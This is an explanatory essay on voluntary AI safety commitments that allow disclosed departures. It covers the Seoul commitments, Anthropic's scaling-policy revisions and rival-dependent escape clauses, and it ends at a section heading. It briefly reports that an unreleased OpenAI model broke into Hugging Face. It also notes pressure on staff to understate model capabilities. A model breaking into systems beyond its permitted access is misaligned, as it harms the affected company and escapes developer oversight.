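# Voluntary AI safety commitments that allow disclosed departures: how to design them and make them hold

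## What these commitments are and why they allow departures

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to do or refrain from something when no law requires it to. Companies make these promises individually, in their own policies, and in groups, usually at a government's invitation. Seven American developers made a set of them to the White House in July 2023, and Ee and O'Brien immediately questioned, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, how much force they would have without legislation. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that sets no consequences for noncompliance. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of ten further principles,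 which came out of talks that followed a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

The most detailed commitments are safety frameworks, in which a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what protections it will then apply. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish one, but each company still sets its own thresholds.

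Most frameworks centre on a conditional commitment. The company names a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which stronger protections become due, and the mitigations that go with it. A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk, such as a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens, or security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company then tests each new model against the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risk, gives a typical case: if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security, controls on who may use the model and how, and real-time monitoring. Such commitments change what companies do. In 2025 several developers applied the heavier safeguards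 as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

Some companies have promised to stop if the protections are not ready in time. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. However, all twelve allow the company to revise the framework.

### Four ways to depart from a promise

People who argue about "broken" AI safety promises often have different events in mind. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has promised four weeks of outside testing before it releases any new model.

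A promise can allow exceptions. Larkfield's text permits a shorter test when a new model replaces one with a serious security flaw. If such a flaw turns up and Larkfield ships the replacement after five days, it has kept its promise. The escape clause is the part of the text that says when, how far and on what conditions the company may make an exception.

In an *amendment*, the company changes the promise itself. In March, Larkfield replaces "four weeks" with "an appropriate period". In April, it releases a model after ten days of testing. Larkfield has always complied with the wording in force at the time, and someone who reads only the current version won't notice that the promise changed.

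*A departure announced in advance.* On 1 May Larkfield publishes a notice that its next model will come out on 15 May after two weeks of testing instead of the required four, because the outside testers are short of staff. The four-week rule will apply again to the model after that. The rule remains published, so anyone can measure the shortfall against it. The two weeks between the notice and the release are the notice period.

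*A breach that others discover.* Larkfield releases a model and mentions "extensive outside testing". In the autumn a former tester tells a newspaper that the testing took six days.

A disclosed deviation is a departure that the company itself makes public, before, during or after the fact. The May notice is the clearest example. An exception or an amendment also counts if the company discloses it. A confession by Larkfield a week after the six-day test would have counted too, although it would have come too late for any objection to matter. The tester's revelation does not count, because the company kept quiet.

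In all four cases the public gets less testing than Larkfield first promised, but what outsiders can check differs. After an exception, they can ask whether its conditions were met. After an announced departure, they can ask whether Larkfield went back to four weeks. After an amendment, they can compare Larkfield's conduct with the original promise only if somebody kept a copy. After an undisclosed breach, they don't know there is anything to ask about until a witness comes forward.

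A company that departs from a commitment can sometimes choose whether to amend it, invoke an escape clause or say nothing. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an implied pledge to pause by amending its policy, and it gave its reasons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company could have tried to use an escape clause in the old text instead. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* recounts that three of them had yet to provide access the following April, which came out only when Politico reported it.

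### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing to a founding text for voluntary commitments that allow disclosed departures. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with Mistral in France, Zhipu in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. "Frontier" AI here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence.

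*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, has three broad outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories agree to assess risks across a model's life and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They must explain how they will stay below those thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

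The text before the numbered paragraphs allows departures. Because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future". When they do, the companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates".

This flexibility was popular at the time. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the room for change. In the same press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

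The commitments allow larger departures than they appear to. The three outcomes are fixed: companies manage risk effectively, are accountable, and are appropriately transparent. But these are so general that a company could claim almost any policy serves them. The approach in paragraphs I to VIII may evolve, and it includes the undertaking in paragraph IV not to develop or deploy a dangerous model. On a literal reading, a signatory could soften even that undertaking, provided it explained why.

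Then there is what the drafters left out.

- **Timing.** A company may publish its update a month before the change, on the day, or a year later. Nothing in the wording calls for advance notice.
- **Limits.** There is no minimum level of protection that survives every change, no maximum length for a departure and no duty to return to the earlier standard. The drafters gave developing science as the ground for change, but they did not rule out other grounds, such as a rival's imminent release.
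- **Consequences.** The text names nobody to judge whether a reason is good enough, and nothing happens to a company that gives none.

Paragraph VII lets companies withhold information on how they carry out the commitments if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. A company that wanted to say little about its reasons could probably use this exception.

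Several signatories missed even the one firm deadline. More organisations joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still not published a framework late that year. Ten of the original sixteen had published one, based on a comparison with METR's list of frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies with evidence up to June 2026.

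Companies have not always kept the promise to give reasons, either. While Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) were grading the twelve documents for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI and Google DeepMind, both bound by the Seoul text, issued new versions of theirs. In February 2025 xAI had committed to have outside "red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, test its safeguards. In the August version it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw its framework with "appropriate governance function". The new versions were public, which was an update of a sort, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording. They acknowledge that the companies' practices may not have changed, or may even have improved, but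 they object that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

### Why a promise needs an exit, and why the exit is dangerous

It is reasonable to let companies change course, because nobody yet knows very well which tests and safeguards will work on future models. A company that has to keep running a useless test also has less time for a useful one. If these were the only reasons to allow departures, the Seoul formula of updating a commitment and explaining why might be nearly enough, but competition is another reason, and it is harder to deal with.

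Imagine two companies, Aster and Birch, that are each about to finish a new model and have promised three months of safety tests before release. A hundred large customers are waiting to sign contracts. If both companies test, they release together and sign about fifty customers each. If Aster skips the tests and Birch does not, Aster has the market to itself for three months and signs eighty, leaving Birch with twenty.

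Aster gains thirty customers by skipping the tests if Birch runs them, and loses thirty by testing if Birch skips. Skipping looks better to Aster's managers either way, and Birch's managers, who have the same figures, reach the same conclusion. So both skip. Each company signs fifty customers, as many as if both had kept their promises, but now both models are on the market untested. Both companies would have preferred that both test, but neither could bring that about alone.

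Real markets are more complicated than this, since some customers will pay for safety and a scandal can cost more than a delay. Formal models of racing also add detail, but the pressure is real. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, describes the same pressure in the AI industry: when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. The Future of Life Institute noted that every such statement depended on several companies in several countries stopping at once under verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to move first. Aster's managers would readily have signed a statement like that, because it would not have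 required them to slow down alone.

If Aster's promise allowed no departures, Aster would keep it for as long as the tests were cheap. But no law backs the promise, so once running the tests meant losing thirty customers, the managers would be likely to abandon it altogether. The public would then lose both the tests and the standard for judging Aster's conduct. If Aster could instead skip the tests whenever it liked by posting a note on its website, it would do what it would have done without any promise.

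Observers disagree about which of these is the worse failure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally by July 2026, some of them citing what competitors might do. Reviewers on the institute's panel called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally. Williams and Freund, writing about Anthropic alone, think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That seems right, but it gives little help to someone who wants to write a commitment that the company will not need to retreat from.

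An obvious way to discourage departures is to make them less profitable, and disclosure can help. If Aster must announce three months ahead that it will skip its tests, its rival Birch has time to cut its own tests and release on the same day, so Aster gains no customers by leaving. The shorter the response lag, which is the time between the start of a company's departure and its rivals' effective reaction, the less the company gains. But the announcement also gives Birch a reason to drop its own tests, so a notice rule could prevent Aster's departure or speed up Birch's. Which effect is stronger depends on details that the Seoul signatories left open.

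Anyone who has to write such a promise, or judge one, therefore needs answers to the following questions:

1. How firm should the promise be, given that the company may later find it very expensive?
2. On what grounds may the company depart from it, how far, and for how long?
3. How early must the company give notice, to whom, and with what reasons?
4. How should rivals be expected to respond to a departure?
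5. What have they actually done, in experiments and in the industry?
6. Who outside the company can check whether it is keeping its word?
7. Would the promise hold better if rivals made it jointly?
8. Can a company give its own promise legal force?
9. When would binding regulation, with rules that apply without the company's consent and penalties for breaking them, do the job better?

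## Choosing how firm to make the promise

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the earlier example, wants to promise that thieves will not get hold of its model's weights. It could word the promise in at least four ways, from firm to loose:

- An unconditional rule: "We will not train another model until outside experts have tried to steal our weights and failed."
- An if-then rule: "If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, we will stop training it until outside experts have tried to steal its weights and failed."
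- A rule conditional on rivals: "We will stop training such a model until its weights are secure, as long as every company with a comparable model does the same."
- A public goal: "We aim to make our weights secure by December, and in January we will publish how far we got."

An unconditional rule is the easiest to check, because nobody has to decide whether a danger has arrived or whether a rival's behaviour excuses a breach. However, the drafter has to know in advance what will be worth doing. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said its teams had used the time to improve the tests. The company then doubled the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent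 tests over thorough ones.

An if-then rule requires little of a company until the danger arrives, so people who disagree about how close the danger is can all support it. But the company that must pay for the safeguards is usually the one that decides whether the danger has arrived. Gallagher gives two examples in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI rated a model "High" for cybersecurity for the first time. Under its framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and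 that the safeguards were due only if the model could also work alone over long periods, which OpenAI had no robust way to measure.

A rule that depends on what rivals do would suit Aster, the company that feared losing thirty customers by testing alone. But Aster cannot see how careful Birch is. If the rule applies until somebody shows that Birch is careless, Aster will keep testing while it is in doubt. If the rule applies only after somebody shows that Birch is careful, Aster may never have to test, and if Birch has adopted the same wording, each will wait for the other.

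A company can set a public goal higher than it would dare to set a rule, and it has less reason to hide a shortfall. But it can also set the goal low, or miss it and carry on, since only its reputation is at stake.

Anthropic's policy has contained all four kinds of wording. In February 2026 the company replaced its best-known promise, an if-then rule, with a mixture of goals, reports and rules that depend on what rivals do.

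### The pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to act on their own. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy listed the security the company would have in place before training an ASL-3 model and the safeguards it would add before releasing one.

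Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. In a footnote, it added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

The levels above ASL-3 were almost entirely undefined. Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and compared this approach to building an aeroplane in flight. So for the most dangerous models, it had promised to stop if it could not meet requirements it had not yet written.

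Anthropic drew attention to the pause, calling it perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals. In the slightly softer launch announcement, Anthropic said the system "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training. The wording was still strong in May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The qualifications, further down, included a clause on rivals' weaker protections and a newly narrowed security standard that drew little notice.

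### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list includes the most expensive measures, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing weights. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

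Anthropic still makes some firm promises. Whatever its rivals do, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in the report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who oversee the company, must both approve any report that relies on this reasoning.

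This means Anthropic could publish a finding that its own model is dangerous, release the model, and still be in full compliance. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause nearly as much alarm as a pause would. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in the critique discussed below, raised a related worry that without a threshold to cross, danger could rise slowly and no single moment would cause alarm.

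The public goals are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and on which it promises to grade its progress openly. By April 2026 it had marked two goals as achieved. It had launched some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can launch a project or finish a report more or less by deciding to. Anthropic also wants to find weaknesses in its own models more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. That goal is a better test of the approach, because the company could plainly fail to meet it.

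An appendix sets out rules that depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their protections. Neither rule applies without that evidence, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions are met. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started with strong mitigations that the company might weaken if rivals did not match them, whereas the new one starts with weaker mitigations and strengthens them if rivals have strong protections or Anthropic has a clear lead. When companies know little about each other's safeguards, their mitigations will often stay at the starting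 level.

Anthropic revised the policy four times by July 2026 without changing this structure. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic was free to pause in circumstances the policy did not cover. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. But outsiders could almost never show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause, so the sentence gives them little more to hold the company to.

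### What the firm version achieved

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Claude 4 Opus was the first model to trigger them, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The classifiers had to withstand jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

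The most detailed account of this work comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. The classifiers were only part of the job, according to Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff also had to:

- build them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap;
- deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked;
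- rule on requests for exemptions;
- get partners who serve the models on other platforms to run the same checks.

These tasks fell to people in different departments who had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy, although he is unsure whether jailbreak resistance was the best use of so much effort.

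We can't compare this with what Anthropic would have done without a policy. Karnofsky was arguing against the old policy's rigidity, which makes his praise for it more persuasive, but he also helped to invent such policies and would like them to have worked. He is less positive about its effect on security. He says it led the company to build up its security team and limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out something as large as a model's weights. But staff were confused about whether the ASL-3 security standard required something achievable but not very ambitious, or something ambitious that the company couldn't meet.

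In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and notes that some companies also built classifiers against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks. Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Karnofsky and METR were already promoting the idea in 2023, and in May 2024 the Seoul signatories promised governments that they would publish a framework. Fewer companies adopted the commitment to pause than the rest of the policy, and several of the frameworks METR compared set no conditions for halting development.

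So the firm version probably did change behaviour, at least inside Anthropic, though it is harder to say whether its firmness was the reason. Karnofsky thinks a policy works mainly because falling short of a public standard is embarrassing, and falling short of a roadmap can be embarrassing too. But the old policy also barred Anthropic from releasing an ASL-3 model until the safeguards were ready, and no product launch depends on the roadmap. Karnofsky reports that people inside the company have argued about whether the new goals will be as powerful, and he calls it an open question. The success of ASL-3 cannot settle it, because Anthropic then risked both embarrassment and a blocked launch.

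### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks reproduced by Futurism, that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

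If rivals had been the only problem, Anthropic could have kept the rule and stated more prominently that it depended on what rivals did. Karnofsky goes further, saying that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea.

One reason is that the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Karnofsky had once imagined a single threshold that would alarm governments when a model crossed it, but nine months after the company activated ASL-3, he still had no compelling evidence either way.

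The next set of safeguards was also out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and staff generally understood those thresholds to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic's announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

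The promise also affected the company's own judgement, because employees who concluded that a model had crossed one of these thresholds might bring the company to a halt. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but he expects people to write more honest reports when an unwelcome finding has no automatic penalty.

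Karnofsky thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance, because they depend on things like the political climate and what evidence would persuade people. In the climate of early 2026, he expected that a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

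Some readers of his post were unconvinced. One replied that a careful company stops being careful if it moves as fast as it can to keep up with careless ones. Another objected that the heads of AI companies help to create the political climate they complain about, and could say publicly that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasoning, make a milder version of this point, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it.

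The timing also looked bad. Futurism noted that the new policy came out in the same week that the US defence secretary gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum to loosen the company's limits on military use. But Anthropic had been working on the policy for much longer. Karnofsky began pressing for it in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says that many staff could read something close to the final draft for at least three months before it came out.

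The argument about judgement should worry a drafter more than the others because it would hold even if Anthropic had no rivals. If the company must stop when its own staff find a danger, the staff have a reason not to find one.

### Whether announcing the change is enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published the fullest criticism in April 2026, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thinks is better than quietly breaking the commitment later. He adds that almost nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it will make later cooperation harder.

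There is good evidence that Anthropic's staff encouraged people to take the pause seriously. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. Hubinger now says he meant only that the text was clear, not that it would never change. Thomas concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as far firmer than they proved to be. He thinks this showed poor judgement, including his own.

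It is less clear how much anyone lost. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that Anthropic used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepts that the policy helped somewhat with recruitment, but he questions whether it made regulation less likely, since the company hoped lawmakers would copy it. Karnofsky says he has seen many claims that people made career decisions because of the promise, but surprisingly few details of who promised what to whom. He also points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

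The open announcement helps people who had not yet acted on the promise. A researcher considering a job at Anthropic in March 2026 could find out that the pause had gone. But the announcement came too late for a researcher who had taken a job there in 2024 because of the pause, or for an official who had put off writing a law because of it. The announcement could also have come sooner. Karnofsky was pressing for the change three months before Anthropic published version 2.2, which repeated the old commitment, and version 3.0 took effect on the day the company announced it. A proposal inside a company is not yet a decision, and Mowshowitz was told that the board had approved the final changes only very recently. Still, outsiders spent a year reading a promise that Karnofsky, one of the people responsible for it, was trying to remove.

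Candour also does not repair the damage to later promises. Thomas was soon describing Anthropic as "committed" to its new risk reporting, and Habryka objected that "intending" was now the honest word. He argued that if the company skipped a report, it could say it had already explained that its policy was not that kind of commitment. Mowshowitz expects other companies to be less willing to make sacrifices for safety now that Anthropic has endorsed the logic of racing. Williams and Freund fear that rivals will cite the change to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Three rivals have also retreated from their pledges to pause, although that does not prove they were following Anthropic.

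Karnofsky answers that regulators should know that companies will not pause alone, because it is true. That is a good reason to have announced the change, and an even better reason to have written the original promise differently. Mowshowitz says that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. The 2023 policy could have stated beside the sentence about pausing, in the same bold type, that the company might withdraw the commitment if rivals did not make a similar one. The policy would have impressed fewer people, but it would also have reduced the number who later felt betrayed.

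### Fitting the wording to the measure

Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious, achievable and likely to do good however events turn out. A drafter can apply that test to each measure instead of choosing one degree of firmness for the whole policy.

Unconditional rules suit measures that a company can carry out whatever its rivals do. Version 3.0 contains several such rules, including a promise not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have added more without giving up much, such as a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

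An if-then rule is more demanding, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it works when the company can build the safeguard in time. The drafter also has to decide what the rule requires if tests are inconclusive. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was comfortably below a threshold, so inconclusive tests were enough to trigger the stronger protections. That worked for ASL-3 because a false alarm only meant that Anthropic ran classifiers it might not have needed. If nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard, a false alarm under the same provision could stop the company for years, and its managers would probably change the rule before letting that happen.

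A promise to pause for that long will probably survive only if it depends on how careful rivals are. The drafter should then state what the company will do when it cannot tell, since that will be the usual situation. Public goals are best kept for research whose results no one can guarantee. Even then, the company can make a firm promise about its effort, which it controls. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for the goals on its roadmap.

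## Writing the clause that permits a departure

A company that ties its promise to its rivals' behaviour also has to state what it may do when a rival is careless. Several companies have used a marginal-risk clause, which lets them lower their protections when a competitor's comparable model has weaker ones. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to a baseline. In these clauses the baseline is a competitor's model, but it could also be a world without AI, the best models of 2023 or the company's own previous model.

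Suppose a rival of Larkfield has released a model that anyone can download and that answers questions about growing dangerous viruses. Larkfield's filters stop its own model from answering the same questions, but they also block some students and vaccine researchers. Since a terrorist can use the rival's model instead, Larkfield's managers can reasonably ask whom the filters still protect.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both justified their clauses in roughly this way. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept that the reasoning is intuitively plausible. They found it, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. But they also point out that it is unusual. An airline, for example, would not persuade its regulator to loosen safety rules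 by arguing that a competitor had killed more people.

### Three clauses and what replaced them

Under Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities. In October 2024 it wrote a much broader exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, kept this wording.

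OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has contained a marginal-risk clause since April 2025. It covers models at the framework's two danger levels, High and Critical, and has the most conditions of the three. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled it out at once.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September.

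| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols |
| Evidence | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the trigger | None specified | None specified |
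| Who decides | Not in the clause | Not in the clause | Not in the clause |
| How far protections may fall | Not to the rival's level, and not so far that overall risk rises meaningfully | No limit | No limit |
| What the company owes | A public acknowledgement, and information to support its claims | An acknowledgement of the overall risk, and a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate | Nothing |
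| When the departure ends | Not in the clause | Not in the clause | Not in the clause |

Google DeepMind removed the line but kept some of the idea. The September 2025 version, which METR still listed as current that December, lets the company lower its recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause has lasted longer. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, as still "the foundation" of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and still linked to the April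 2025 version of the framework. The clause remains in effect until OpenAI replaces that version.

In February 2026, Anthropic deleted its commitment to pause. That left less need for exceptions, so it also deleted the clause that permitted departures. It began comparing itself with rivals as part of its ordinary decisions about whether to go ahead.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other companies' models earlier, when they decide whether their own model is dangerous. Meta's critical level applies only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models with public weights, and Amazon uses similar wording. This approach is harder for outsiders to follow than an escape clause. If an equally capable model is already public, Meta's model may never reach the critical level, so Meta doesn't have to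 add safeguards and has no departure to disclose.

### What must have happened, and how the company can know

The trigger should match the reason for the exception. Larkfield's filters became less useful because a terrorist could use the other model. A terrorist can't use a model that a rival has built but not released, unless somebody steals it. Yet OpenAI's clause covers a rival that develops a dangerous model without releasing it, although OpenAI mentioned only a rival that "releases" one in its announcement. Anthropic's clause went further and did not require the rival's model to exist yet.

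To use such a clause soundly, according to Williams and colleagues, a company must get three judgements right:

1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. The rival's mitigations are weaker.
3. Lowering its own mitigations would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies find the first judgement difficult even for their own models. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, were inconclusive. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Outsiders with unusually good access may reach a different view from the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that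 they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company judging a rival often has only press releases and published test scores, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.

The second judgement can go wrong because companies keep some mitigations secret. If Larkfield sends a rival's model a hundred questions about viruses and gets a hundred answers, it knows that no filter stopped them, but not whether the rival's staff review such conversations, close the accounts and call the police. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection with different techniques. Since companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own mitigations work, they are unlikely to measure a competitor's reliably.

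These mistakes don't cancel out, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's protections. The clause should therefore specify that the stronger protection applies when the evidence is inconclusive. "Rigorously confirm" is a good standard for lowering safeguards, although OpenAI does not explain how it would meet it. Much weaker evidence should be enough to raise safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

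A trigger can be unclear even when it depends on the company's own models. Anthropic's promises to delay development in certain competitive situations apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to a document from the day before, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but one of the promises also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the first half of its trigger may now be satisfied. The second half still requires a clear lead over competitors. A drafter could avoid this uncertainty by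 requiring the company to announce, with a date, whether each trigger has occurred.

### Who decides, and how far protections may fall

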